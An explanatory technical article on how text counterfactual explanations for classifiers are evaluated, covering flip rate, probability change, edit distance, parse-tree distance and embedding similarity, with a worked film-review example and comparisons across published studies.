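# How text counterfactuals are evaluated: label flip, edit size, fluency and change of the true label

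## What a text counterfactual is and what it has to achieve

A text counterfactual is an edited version of a text that makes a classifier give a different label. Researchers use these edits to explain a classifier's decisions, and use closely related edits to test and train classifiers.

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text one label from a fixed list, for instance "positive" or "negative" for a film review. It usually computes a probability for each label and outputs the most probable one as its prediction. The prediction can differ from the true label, which is the label the text ought to have according to competent readers or the dataset's labelling rule (for example, a rule based on the number of stars the reviewer gave). Readers and the rule mostly agree, but where they don't, anyone who refers to the true label has to specify which standard they are using.

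The explained model is the classifier whose decision someone wants to understand. It may be a network trained for a single task or a general-purpose language model. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten language models to label a text, edit it as little as possible so that their own label would change, and then label the edited text.

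A text counterfactual answers the question of how the input would have to change for the prediction to be different (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021, *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*). Work on text inherited this question from work on decisions about people. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, gave the example of a loan applicant who is turned down with an income of £30,000 and learns that an income of £45,000 would have brought an offer. The applicant can use this information without knowing how the model works internally, which may involve millions of interacting variables.

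A single counterfactual shows only part of what a decision depends on. If the closest counterfactual changes an applicant's race, the decision depended on race. But as Wachter and colleagues point out, the decision may have depended on race even if the closest counterfactual leaves it unchanged, because another counterfactual might change it. Similarly, if replacing one adjective flips a prediction, that adjective mattered in that sentence, but other words may have mattered too.

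### The optimisation problem

Many changes to an application would turn a refusal into an offer, most of them absurdly large. Wachter and colleagues therefore asked for the "closest possible world", a phrase from the philosophy of counterfactual statements: the smallest change to the facts under which the outcome differs. Kalyvas and colleagues use the form that is now standard for classifiers, which in slightly tidied notation reads

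$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \neq f(x).$$

Here $x$ is the original text, $x'$ is any candidate edited text, $f$ is the explained model and $d$ is a distance. The solution $x^{*}$ is the text nearest to $x$ for which $f$ predicts a different label.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation*, write the constraint as $f(x') = y'$, where $y'$ is a particular target label. With two labels, the two constraints are equivalent. With more than two, the explanation depends on which target is chosen. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) give an example in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, where a model is asked where to find a clean pillow case that is not in use and answers "the drawer". Deleting "not" makes the bed the right place, which explains why the model didn't answer "on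 the bed". Explaining why it didn't answer "in the laundry hamper" requires changing "clean" to "dirty" instead.

In Wachter and colleagues' original version the constraint is a penalty:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda \, (f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x').$$

The first term grows as the model's output gets further from the target $y'$, the second grows as the candidate gets further from the original, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. In practice they solved for $x'$, raised $\lambda$, and solved again until the solution was close enough. They also started the search from several random points, partly because it can get stuck and partly because the different places where it gets stuck can serve as alternative explanations.

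Neither formula specifies $d$, and the answer depends heavily on it. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their entrance exam score and their race, coded 0 or 1, then asked what would have to change for a student to receive an average prediction. For one student, with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, the ordinary squared distance left both figures almost unchanged and set race to −1.0, a meaningless value. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the result was a grade average of 8.4 and an exam score of 20.6. When they also scaled each variable by its standard deviation, the result was 2.9 and 34.1. As a default, they suggested adding up the absolute changes, each divided by a measure of how much that variable normally varies, because this tends to give solutions that change only a few variables.

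### Why text is harder than a table of numbers

The race variable in that experiment could take only two values, with none in between, so the researchers tried both. Each position in a text is also a discrete variable, but with tens of thousands of possible values. The number of positions can change too, so Ross and colleagues define an edit as a mapping from a sequence of $N$ tokens (words or pieces of words) to a sequence of $M$ tokens. This makes text harder to search than numerical data. A solver can raise an income by a pound and see which way the output moves, but it has no intermediate word to try between "long" and "short".

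There are too many possible edits to try them all. For a 12-word review and a vocabulary of 50,000, replacing one word gives about 600,000 candidates and replacing two gives about 165 billion, without counting insertions or deletions. Practical methods therefore try only some of the possible edits. MiCE, by Ross and colleagues, masks the words to which the prediction is most sensitive, has a language model fill the gaps with the target label as a hint, and stops once the classifier gives a candidate that label. This took about 15 seconds for a film review of some 230 tokens, and it does not guarantee the smallest edit. An earlier method by David Martens and Foster Provost avoided much of the difficulty by only deleting words, for instance to find out what made a classifier label a website "adult", but deletion alone cannot produce most of the edits that a person would think of.

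Distance is also harder to define for text than for numbers. Two incomes differ by a number of pounds, and the only argument is over how to scale it. Replacing "long" with "short" or with "lengthy" changes one word in either case, but "short" changes the meaning far more. Wang and colleagues list distances that count word edits, distances between grammatical trees and distances between numerical representations of meaning, and the task itself doesn't determine which to use. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) also need a distance for their formal definition in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, but they chose not to specify one and left experts to judge what counts as a similar text.

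The edited text must also be something a person could plausibly write. Wachter and colleagues noticed a similar problem with images, where a change too faint for people to see can alter the label, apparently because the altered image falls outside the distribution of real images. They concluded that coming from a possible world matters at least as much for a counterfactual as being close to the original. A range can exclude an impossible grade average such as 8.4, but no comparable bound separates English from an arbitrary string of English words.

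### Explaining a model and making data

Wachter and colleagues stress that a counterfactual explanation describes what a model "believes", which need not match reality. Their example is a man who trusts a woman because she is a Capricorn. "If she weren't a Capricorn, he wouldn't trust her" correctly describes his belief, whether or not astrology is true. Similarly, an edit that explains a classifier succeeds if it changes the classifier's prediction, even if the reason for the change is silly, because that reason is a finding about the classifier.

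People who edit texts to make training or test data need the edits to change the true label. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to revise film reviews so that the opposite label applied, the text stayed coherent and nothing changed without need. The researchers read every revision themselves, without using a classifier, and rejected roughly 2%, either as spam or because the sentiment was still the same. A recurrent network trained on the original reviews labelled 79.3% of original test reviews correctly but only 55.7% of the revised ones. The same kind of network, trained on both original and revised reviews, reached 81.7% and 92.0% respectively. That improvement depends on the new labels being right, since a revised review that still reads as negative but carries the label "positive"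 is an error in the training set.

Gardner and colleagues used the same principle to make test data for ten datasets. For example, changing "chow dogs" to "cats" in a true statement about a picture of two dogs makes the statement false. They call these data contrast sets, which are test texts that people have edited slightly so that the true label changes. The contrast sets lowered models' scores by up to 25%. Gardner and colleagues deliberately kept models out of the editing, because editors who see a model's output start to tailor their edits to that model's quirks. However, Madsen and colleagues point out that examples made without a model cannot explain that model.

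The same edit can be useful as an explanation and harmful as training data. Ross and colleagues show a review that praises a war film from start to finish and ends in "7/10". MiCE changed the rating to "4/10", and the classifier's prediction went from positive to negative although the text remained overwhelmingly favourable. This edit is a valuable explanation because it shows that the classifier relies on the rating and may ignore the rest of the review. But if the edited review is added to a training set with the label "negative", the next classifier learns the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues warn against this reuse.

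Ross and colleagues also compared MiCE's edits with human ones on 76 film reviews. People had edited these reviews to change the true label, and their edits had also flipped the classifier's prediction. On average, MiCE changed about 30% of the original words that people had changed. Ross and colleagues suggest that a review can have several good counterfactuals, which may explain part of the gap. It would be unwise to grade an explanation by how closely it resembles a human edit. Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should also change the true label, partly because Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that counterfactual explanations are formally equivalent to adversarial examples, which are slightly changed inputs that cause a model to make an error.

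### Four tests

From these requirements come four tests of an edited text.

- Flip: the explained model's prediction has to change, and the share of edited texts for which it does is the flip rate.
- Closeness: the edited text should stay near the original, by the number of words changed or by similarity of meaning.
- Fluency: the edited text should read like something a person would write, which researchers usually estimate from how predictable a language model finds it.
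- True-label change: competent readers, or the dataset's labelling rule, should give the edited text a different label from the original.

Automatic evaluation in recent papers mostly covers only label flip, edit size and fluency. *iFlip* (2026), which refines counterfactuals over several rounds of feedback, measures "validity, minimality, and fluency" and describes these as the commonly used metrics. *Macro* (2026) applies the same three to counterfactuals in several languages. Kalyvas and colleagues measure flips and closeness to the original text, leave out fluency, and check whether the edits fall on words that human annotators had marked as evidence. None of these automatic measures records whether the true label has changed.

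Papers use different names for the flip rate. *iFlip* calls it "label flipping rate", *Macro* calls it "soft label flipping rate", Kalyvas and colleagues call it "faithfulness", and many papers call it "validity". Wang and colleagues define validity as the share of edited texts that receive the target label, and note that the label may come from a trained classifier, a vote among several models or human annotators. When human annotators assign the labels, validity measures change of the true label, which is different from the flip rate.

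### An example with five edits

A single short review is enough to show how the tests work and where they pull apart:

> The acting is superb but the film is far too long. 4/10

It has 12 words, counting the rating as one, and its true label is negative. It includes a rating because both MiCE and human editors change ratings. Ross and colleagues found that, in the smallest edits MiCE made to film reviews, "4/10" topped the list of tokens removed unusually often to get a positive prediction. One of Kaushik and colleagues' workers raised "3 stars out of 10" to 8, but also changed the "worst" scenes to the "wildest" in the same sentence.

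Suppose a sentiment classifier gives this review a probability of 0.10 of being positive and predicts "positive" whenever the probability is above 0.5. The probabilities in the table are invented for illustration. The target label is "positive" for all five edits.

| | Change | Resulting text | Probability of "positive" (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | The acting is superb but the film is far too long. 4/10 | 0.10 |
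| E1 | film → movie | The acting is superb but the movie is far too long. 4/10 | 0.55 |
| E2 | 4/10 → 9/10 | The acting is superb but the film is far too long. 9/10 | 0.60 |
| E3 | but → and; far → never; 4/10 → 9/10 | The acting is superb and the film is never too long. 9/10 | 0.95 |
| E4 | long → masterpiece | The acting is superb but the film is far too masterpiece. 4/10 | 0.45 |
| E5 | new text | I loved every minute of this film. | 0.99 |

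## Flip rate: whether the model changes its prediction

For $N$ original texts $x_1, \dots, x_N$, each with one edited text $x'_i$, the flip rate is

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x'_i) \neq f(x_i)\right],$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. In the worked example, E1, E2, E3 and E5 raise the probability of "positive" above 0.5, while E4 stops at 0.45. The flip rate of these five edits is therefore 4/5, or 80%.

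Computing the flip rate takes two runs of the classifier per text and no human judgement. However, papers define the terms in its formula differently, which can change the result as much as switching from a bad counterfactual method to a good one.

### Why published rates are hard to compare

The formula above counts a change to any other label. Some researchers count only edits that reach the target label $y'_i$, which makes the condition $f(x'_i) = y'_i$. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) uses this stricter count. In one example, the task is school arithmetic and the label is the answer. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 16 to a problem about the weight of a box of sweets. The researchers then told it to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25, and it changed 2 pounds of jelly beans to 3. It answered 26 to the revised problem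 (the correct answer is 22). This edit counts as a flip under the formula above but not under the stricter condition. Most of the seven models in the study reached the target on fewer than 10% of these arithmetic problems.

Counting any change of label is the same as counting changes to a given target when there are only two labels, but with many labels it can give high scores to edits that have little to do with the original text. If an unrelated text were equally likely to receive any of 14 labels, its label would differ from the original one 93% of the time and match a given target 7% of the time. Something like this seems to have happened in one experiment. *Generate Your Counterfactuals* (Madaan, Padhi and colleagues, 2021) compared its own method, GYC, with one that takes the first two words of the original and writes the rest with no signal to change the label. On Yelp reviews, which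 have two labels, this second method changed the label 36% of the time, against 70% for GYC. On DBpedia, which has 14 classes, it changed the label 75% of the time, against 72% for GYC. Madaan and colleagues attribute this to the number of classes and the overlap between them, such as between "Natural Place" and "Village".

Papers also differ in which original texts they include. In *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation*, Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues (2024) had language models edit texts to change a classifier's prediction, and scored only texts whose original version the classifier had labelled correctly. This fits their prompt, which presents the classifier's label as correct. If the classifier had labelled a negative review positive, the language model would be instructed to make the review negative, which it already is.

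Excluding the examples that the classifier got wrong can change the flip rate considerably. In SNLI, one of their datasets, the classifier reads a pair of sentences and decides whether the first (the premise) entails the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or leaves it open. Their classifier was right on about 86% of the original pairs, and edits by GPT-4, when prompted directly, flipped 78% of those correct predictions. Over all pairs, the flip rate could be anywhere from 67% to 81%, depending on how many of the wrong predictions also flipped. The exclusion also leaves out decisions that people often most want explained, because those are often the classifier's mistakes.

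Sometimes the generator produces no usable edit. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues report these cases separately. On a set of yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, Gemma 2 9B produced a usable edit for only 16% of the scenarios, and 37% of those edits changed the prediction to the target. The model therefore succeeded on about 6% of all scenarios, which a reader could not tell from the 37% alone.

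The flip rate also depends on how multiple edits of the same text are counted. GYC generates $K$ edited texts for each original, and Madaan and colleagues score each original by the share of its $K$ edits that receive a new label. They take these labels from a separately trained classifier, so a flip means that a second model agrees that the label changed. Counting an original as flipped if any of its edits succeeds gives a much higher score for the same edits. If each edit has an independent 30% chance of flipping the prediction, the average over edits is 30%, but at least one of five edits succeeds 83% of the time.

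Even with all of these choices fixed, the flip rate depends on the classifier as well as the edits. In the paper that introduced *iFlip*, *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B edit SNLI premises using the direct prompt of Bhattacharjee and colleagues. The edits flipped 40% of the predictions of a classifier built on the language model BERT and 76% of those of one built on RoBERTa. The edited texts were apparently the same for both classifiers, since their average perplexity is identical to two decimal places.

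### Probability change

The flip rate treats E4, which reaches 0.45, like an edit that does nothing. It also treats E1, at 0.55, like E5, at 0.99. Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer (2024), in *CEval*, a benchmark for methods that generate counterfactuals, therefore add a second measure, the mean rise in the target label's probability:

$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ P_f(y'_i \mid x'_i) - P_f(y'_i \mid x_i) \right].$$

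Here $P_f(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the explained model assigns to label $y$ for text $x$. In the worked example the original has a probability of 0.10, so the five rises are 0.45, 0.50, 0.85, 0.35 and 0.89. They sum to 3.04, and the probability change is their mean, 0.608. E4 adds 0.35 to the sum, although it adds nothing to the flip rate.

The change in the target label's probability helps tell near misses from complete failures, but it can't replace the flip rate. Two edits that each raise the probability from 0.10 to 0.45 have a mean rise of 0.35 and no flips. One edit that raises it from 0.10 to 0.80 and another that leaves it at 0.10 have the same mean rise and one flip. The possible rise also depends on the starting probability. From 0.10 the probability can rise by up to 0.90, but from 0.48 by at most 0.52, even though a rise of 0.03 would flip the prediction.

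A larger rise in probability is not always better. The optimisation problem is to find the nearest text on the other side of the decision boundary (the point where the prediction changes, here 0.5), and going further past the boundary does not improve the solution. E1 changes one word and reaches 0.55, while E3 makes three replacements and reaches 0.95. E1 is the better answer if the aim is to find the smallest change that flips this classifier. But an edit that barely crosses the boundary may stop working if someone retrains the classifier with slightly different data. A high flip rate with a low probability change suggests that many edits are close to the boundary, and whether that is a fault depends on what the edits are for.

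With more than two labels, a prediction can also flip to a label other than the target. Such a flip counts fully towards the flip rate but does little to raise the target's probability. On SNLI, two of the methods that Nguyen and colleagues tested both flipped 39% of predictions, but their probability changes were 0.33 and 0.10. Perhaps the second method's flips often landed on a label other than the target.

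### Generators that query the classifier

Some generators, including MiCE and *iFlip*, query the classifier being explained while they generate edits. In *iFlip*, a language model writes an edit and the classifier labels it. If the label isn't the target, the language model receives feedback and tries again, up to five more times. The feedback may be the classifier's confidence, a list of influential words or the language model's own written criticism of its edit.

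Such a generator fails almost only on texts for which its search ran out of attempts, so with an effective search and enough attempts its flip rate approaches 100%. The flip rate then measures how well the search finds flips, and an edit can flip the prediction without being a good explanation. For example, a generator could find that "I loved every minute of this film", the text of E5, gets the label "positive" and return it for every negative review. It would score 100% on those reviews without explaining any of them. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, MiCE flipped the prediction on every film review and crowd workers' edits flipped it on 85%, but only MiCE could check its edits against the classifier.

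The flip rates below are percentages from the main experiment of Wang, Wang and Feldhus, in which the explained models are BERT classifiers. The "single attempt" rows use the direct prompt of Bhattacharjee and colleagues, and the *iFlip* rows use written criticism as feedback.

| Generator | Method | Film reviews (2 labels) | News topics (4 labels) | SNLI, premise edited (3 labels) | SNLI, hypothesis edited (3 labels) |
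|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | single attempt | 58.5 | 30.8 | 30.5 | 40.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | *iFlip* | 98.4 | 73.5 | 63.8 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | single attempt | 68.4 | 16.4 | 45.4 | 52.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | *iFlip* | 98.0 | 73.2 | 59.6 | 75.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | single attempt | 92.4 | 41.6 | 40.2 | 53.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | *iFlip* | 99.6 | 90.0 | 56.6 | 68.0 |

The search accepts an edit only if the model predicts the target label, but the formula for these rates counts any change of label. If the last attempt on a news article changes the predicted topic to one that is neither the original nor the target, the search has failed, but the edit still counts as a flip.

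On film reviews *iFlip* is so close to 100% that the rate can hardly distinguish one version from another. An ablation with OLMo 2 7B suggests that repetition does most of the work there. Without any feedback, the generator still flipped 96.4% of the reviews, and the different kinds of feedback brought this to between 96.4% and 98.5%. If a single attempt succeeds 58.5% of the time and attempts are independent, six attempts would succeed 99.5% of the time, which leaves little for feedback to add. (The prompts differ, so this comparison is rough.)

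SNLI premises are harder. Six independent attempts, each with a 30.5% chance of success, would give a flip rate of 89%, but the version without feedback reached only 50.8%, so every attempt seems to fail on some texts. Feedback helped here, and the paper concludes that it generally does. But when the researchers told the generator to focus on randomly chosen words, the rate rose to 67.2%, higher than with any kind of genuine feedback. Feedback may help partly because it makes the generator try something different.

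Wang, Wang and Feldhus also let the generator continue after its first success, and the flip rate fell because later revisions undid some of the flips. In another test, edits made to flip BERT's prediction flipped RoBERTa's substantially less often than edits made for RoBERTa did. This suggests that the search adapts to the classifier it queries, which doesn't count against the edits as explanations of BERT.

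### Language models that explain themselves

When a language model explains its own prediction by editing the text, it has to label the edited text in a new conversation. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) point out in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* that a chat model may otherwise give the opposite label only because someone asked for that label earlier in the chat.

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues measured the effect of the earlier conversation by labelling the same edited texts with and without it. In one task, which was to predict from a description of a person whether they earn more than $50,000 a year, 67% of Llama 3.3 70B's edits reached the target label in a new conversation, compared with 99% when the earlier conversation was in view. For Mistral Small 24B the figures were 53% and 99%. The edits were the same in both cases, so the increase must come from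 the conversation. On the yes-or-no decisions about people, the earlier conversation mostly lowered the rate, from 90% to 77% for Llama 3.3 70B. Since the bias can raise or lower the rate, nobody can correct for it afterwards.

Kalyvas and colleagues had the model assign the first label and write the edit in one conversation, so that it could see its first prediction while editing, and then label the edited text in a separate stage. This arrangement gave the highest flip rate in 12 of their 20 settings. A two-step prompt, in which the model first names the evidence for its prediction and then edits that evidence, lowered the flip rate, but the edits stayed closer to the original text and more often changed words that human annotators had marked as evidence.

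Random sampling is another problem, because it can change the label even when the text stays the same. A language model usually draws each word at random according to its probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most probable word. Suppose the model in the worked example instead answers "positive" with exactly the probabilities in the table. Two runs on the unedited review would then give different labels 18% of the time ($2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9$). The expected flip rate for the five edits would be 67% instead of 80%, because the model would often label E1 and E2 "negative" and sometimes label E4 "positive".

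Researchers can avoid this by labelling at temperature 0, or at least measure it by labelling the unedited texts twice and reporting how often the labels differ. Randomness in writing the edits is less of a problem, but another run would give different edits and a somewhat different flip rate. *iFlip*'s generators ran at a temperature of 0.9, while the BERT classifiers always gave the same label to the same text. Anyone who keeps drawing edits until one flips the prediction is running a search, with the consequences already described.

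*Macro* trains language models to write better edits of their own inputs. The model samples several edits of each text, and a score ranks them by whether they reach the target label, how far they move the model away from its original label and how close they stay to the original text. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the best edit and less likely to produce the worst. In evaluation, however, *Macro* counts any change of label, even if the edit misses the target, and calls the result the "soft label flipping rate". This rate could be considerably higher than one that counts only edits that reach the target, because the two datasets have six and seven labels.

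*Macro* reports an average relative improvement of 12.55% over the same models with a step-by-step prompt and no such training. In absolute terms, the flip rate rose by about 6 percentage points. For Qwen3 8B it went from 50% to 64% on Bible verses, and for Gemma 3 12B from 81% to 85% on general topics. Some of the increase probably comes from less copying, since the untrained models often returned the original text unchanged and training cut such copies by 58% on average. Because the same model writes and labels the edits, training also changes the model that the edits are supposed to explain, although *Macro* reports that it still classifies original texts as well as before.

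Model size made a larger difference in the experiments of Kalyvas and colleagues. Across models with 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, flip rate correlated with size at 0.87 and rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues found a less regular pattern. On the income task and the decisions about people, the larger Llama and Gemma models reached the target more often than the smaller ones. But the 7B Mistral model did better than the 24B one, reaching 68% against 53% on the income task and 86% against 84% on the decisions.

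Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at finding the evidence behind their own decisions. Another explanation is that a capable model can write a review that anyone would call positive and then call it positive itself, which takes skill at the task but no knowledge of its own decision boundary. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) give some support to this explanation in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. They found that models asked for a counterfactual don't spontaneously try to predict their own answer to it, and that they tend to produce "trivially valid" counterfactuals, which flip the prediction but reveal little about what it depended on.

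In an ablation, *Macro* removed closeness to the original text from the score used to train Qwen3 8B. The model started to rewrite the texts heavily, which raised its flip rate in all seven languages.

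## Closeness: edit distance and semantic similarity

A heavy rewrite such as E5 flips the prediction but shows little about what the classifier responded to. Researchers detect such rewrites by counting changed words or by comparing the grammar or meaning of the two texts.

### Levenshtein distance

The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other. To compute it in words, let $a_1, \dots, a_n$ be the words of the original text and $b_1, \dots, b_m$ those of the edited text. Let $D(i,j)$ be the distance between the first $i$ words of the original and the first $j$ words of the edited text. Turning $i$ words into an empty text takes $i$ deletions, and building $j$ words from an empty text takes $j$ insertions, so $D(i,0) = i$ and $D(0,j) = j$. Every other value follows from three earlier ones:

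$$D(i,j) = \min \begin{cases} D(i-1,j) + 1 \\ D(i,j-1) + 1 \\ D(i-1,j-1) + \mathbf{1}[a_i \neq b_j] \end{cases}$$

The first line deletes $a_i$ and the second inserts $b_j$. The third pairs the two words, which adds nothing to the distance if they are the same and one substitution if they differ. The distance between the full texts is $D(n,m)$.

This table shows the calculation for changing "is far too long" to "is not long":

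| | (empty) | is | not | long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| is | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| far | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| too | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| long | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The bottom right cell gives the distance, which is 2. One way to achieve it is to replace "far" with "not" and delete "too".

In the worked example, E1, E2 and E4 each have a distance of 1, E3 has a distance of 3 and E5 has a distance of 11. The shortest sequence of edits for E5 keeps "film" (the seventh word of both texts), replaces the six words before it and deletes the five after it. E1, E2 and E4 are very different edits despite having the same distance. E1 swaps a word for a synonym, E2 more than doubles the rating and E4 produces a sentence that isn't English. Edit distance counts the differences but doesn't measure how much each one matters.

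Counting characters instead of words gives a different order. E2 is then 1 edit from the original, E1 is 5, E3 is 8 and E4 is 11, because "masterpiece" has 11 letters and none of them appear in "long". E4 is closer to the original than E3 in words but further away in characters. Papers aren't always clear about which unit they use. Bhattacharjee and colleagues introduce their distance as a measure of word edits, then define it as the number of single-character edits.

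### Dividing by length

Ten changed words are most of a 12-word review but a small part of a 230-word one, so researchers usually divide the distance by a length. Ross and colleagues divide by the number of words in the original:

$$\frac{\text{lev}(x, x')}{|x|}$$

They give the range of this measure as 0 to 1, but it can go higher if the edited text is longer than the original. If E5 were the original and the 12-word review were the edit, the result would be 11/7, or about 1.57. Bhattacharjee and colleagues divide by the length of the longer text, which does keep the result between 0 and 1:

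$$\frac{\text{lev}(x, x')}{\max(|x|, |x'|)}$$

The choice between these two formulas can change which method scores better. Suppose one method replaces five words of the 12-word review, and another only adds "I loved every minute of this film" at the end. The five replacements score 5/12, or 0.42, under both formulas. The seven added words score 7/12, or 0.58, under the first formula and 7/19, or 0.37, under the second. The replacements are therefore the smaller edit under the first formula but the larger one under the second.

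McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, subtract the mean normalised distance from 1, so a higher score means a closer text. They do not state the divisor or whether they count words or characters. The "Similarity" formula in the survey by Wang and colleagues is instead an average distance, so a higher value means a less similar text. Comparing figures from different papers therefore requires checking the direction of the scale as well as the divisor.

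The average distance also depends on which edits it includes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested CheckList, a tool that produces test cases from templates and word substitutions. On film reviews it had the lowest average distance of any method, 0.013, but it flipped only 2.6% of predictions. Edits that change almost nothing lower the average distance but usually fail to flip the prediction. Averaging over successful edits alone would exclude these failures, but it may favor a weak method that succeeds only on texts that need very small edits. It is fairer to compare two methods on the texts for which both succeeded.

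Some methods have an advantage on closeness because of their settings or how their results are reported. McAleese and Keane compared HotFlip and CLOSS, which replace individual tokens, with the prompts of Bhattacharjee and colleagues. They allowed HotFlip and CLOSS to change at most 30% of the tokens. If their distance counts tokens, this limit guarantees a similarity of at least 0.70. On short film-review sentences, HotFlip scored 0.86 and CLOSS 0.75, while the prompts, which had no such limit, scored 0.70 and 0.72. Ross and colleagues give MiCE an advantage by reporting the edit with the smallest distance when it finds several successful edits of a text.

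Within a single experiment, where these choices stay the same, edit distance can show differences that don't appear in the flip rate. Ross and colleagues withheld the target label from MiCE's language model during training, editing or both. The flip rate on film reviews stayed between 99.4% and 100%, but the average edit grew from 17% of the original's length to between 33% and 37%.

### Comparing parse trees

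A parse tree divides a sentence into phrases, then smaller phrases, and finally single words with their parts of speech. Tree edit distance is the smallest number of node insertions, deletions and relabellings needed to turn one tree into another. Deleting a node attaches its children to the node above it.

Researchers can compare the trees with or without the words. Without them, E1 and E2 are at distance 0 from the original, because a noun replaces a noun and a rating replaces a rating. E4 is at distance 1 or more, because it replaces an adjective with a noun, and the parser may also label the surrounding phrase differently. Tree edit distance can therefore distinguish E4 from E1 and E2, which the word count can't.

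It is also less sensitive to some changes of order. Swapping the two halves of the example sentence gives "The film is far too long but the acting is superb", which has the same words and nearly the same meaning. The swap takes eight word edits, but the two trees, compared without words, differ only because "far too long" has more structure than "superb".

An edit can change a text's meaning even when the tree distance is small. Without words in the trees, replacing "long" with "short" adds nothing to the distance. If the trees include the words, it adds as much as replacing "long" with "lengthy". The measure also depends on a parser, which may make mistakes on informal or ungrammatical text. It is best treated as a measure of how much the grammar changed.

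### Sentence embeddings and BERTScore

To compare meanings, researchers mostly use an encoder, a neural network that converts text into vectors (lists of numbers). The encoder computes a vector for each token, taking the surrounding tokens into account, and then combines these into one vector for the whole text, often by averaging them. This vector is the text's embedding. Doing this for the original and the edited text gives two embeddings, $u$ and $v$, and their semantic similarity is usually the cosine of the angle between them:

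$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

For example, the vectors (4, 3) and (3, 4) have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96. Vectors that point in the same direction have a cosine of 1, and vectors at right angles have a cosine of 0. The calculation is the same for real embeddings, which have hundreds of dimensions.

BERTScore skips the step of combining the token vectors. It compares each token of one text with every token of the other and keeps the highest cosine. If $u_1, \dots, u_n$ are the token vectors of the original and $v_1, \dots, v_m$ those of the edited text, then

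$$P = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \max_i \cos(u_i, v_j), \qquad R = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j \cos(u_i, v_j), \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

Precision, $P$, falls when the edited text contains something with no counterpart in the original, and recall, $R$, falls when the edited text leaves something out. $F_1$ combines the two.

BERTScore averages over tokens, so a single change affects the score less in a longer text. Suppose one word changes, its best match has a cosine similarity of 0.5, and all the other words match perfectly. The score is then 11.5/12, or 0.96, for a 12-word review and 229.5/230, or 0.998, for a 230-word one. Real scores differ somewhat because changing a word also shifts the vectors of its neighbours. A one-word edit that reverses the verdict of a long review can therefore score almost as well as no edit.

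The choice of encoder can change what the cosine measures. *CFE2* (Xu, Lamba and colleagues, 2024) explains a search engine's ranking by editing the query until a lower-ranked document overtakes the top one. It reports both BERTScore and a cosine, but takes the vectors for the cosine from the search model being explained. That model ranks documents using the same vectors, so the cosine measures how far the edit moved the query inside the model and isn't an independent check on whether the query kept its meaning.

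The main advantage of comparing meanings is that a good paraphrase can score well. "Wonderful performances, yet this movie drags on endlessly. 4/10" says roughly the same as the original review, but the rating is the only text they share. Its Levenshtein distance from the original is 11, the same as E5's, although E5 gives the opposite verdict. A semantic measure should place the paraphrase much closer to the original than it places E5.

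### Negation and opposites

Semantic measures are less reliable when a small edit reverses the meaning, partly because encoders learn from the contexts in which words appear, and opposites appear in much the same contexts. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the example of "the water is hot" and "the water is cold", where the shared context leads encoders to represent "hot" and "cold" similarly. According to *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), the problem persists in modern transformer encoders.

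Negation causes a similar problem. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) notes that pairs such as "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" have high cosine similarity. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example in which changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a 44-word sentence gave a cosine similarity of 0.96. Negating one of the sentences instead gave 0.98, so by this measure reversing the meaning was a smaller change than adding emphasis.

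Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026) tested this more systematically in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*. They inserted "not" into Dutch and English sentences and, for comparison, an article such as "the", which should not change the meaning. With FastText, an older method that builds on vectors for single words, the sentences with "not" stayed closer to the original than those with an extra article. With GroNLP, a Dutch encoder, the negated versions of short job-skill descriptions moved clearly further away. But the insertions could go in front of any word, so many of the sentences were ungrammatical, which may explain some of the movement. With a third encoder, MPNet, some insertions made the embedding point in almost the opposite direction, which Keuren and colleagues attribute to the shift in word positions.

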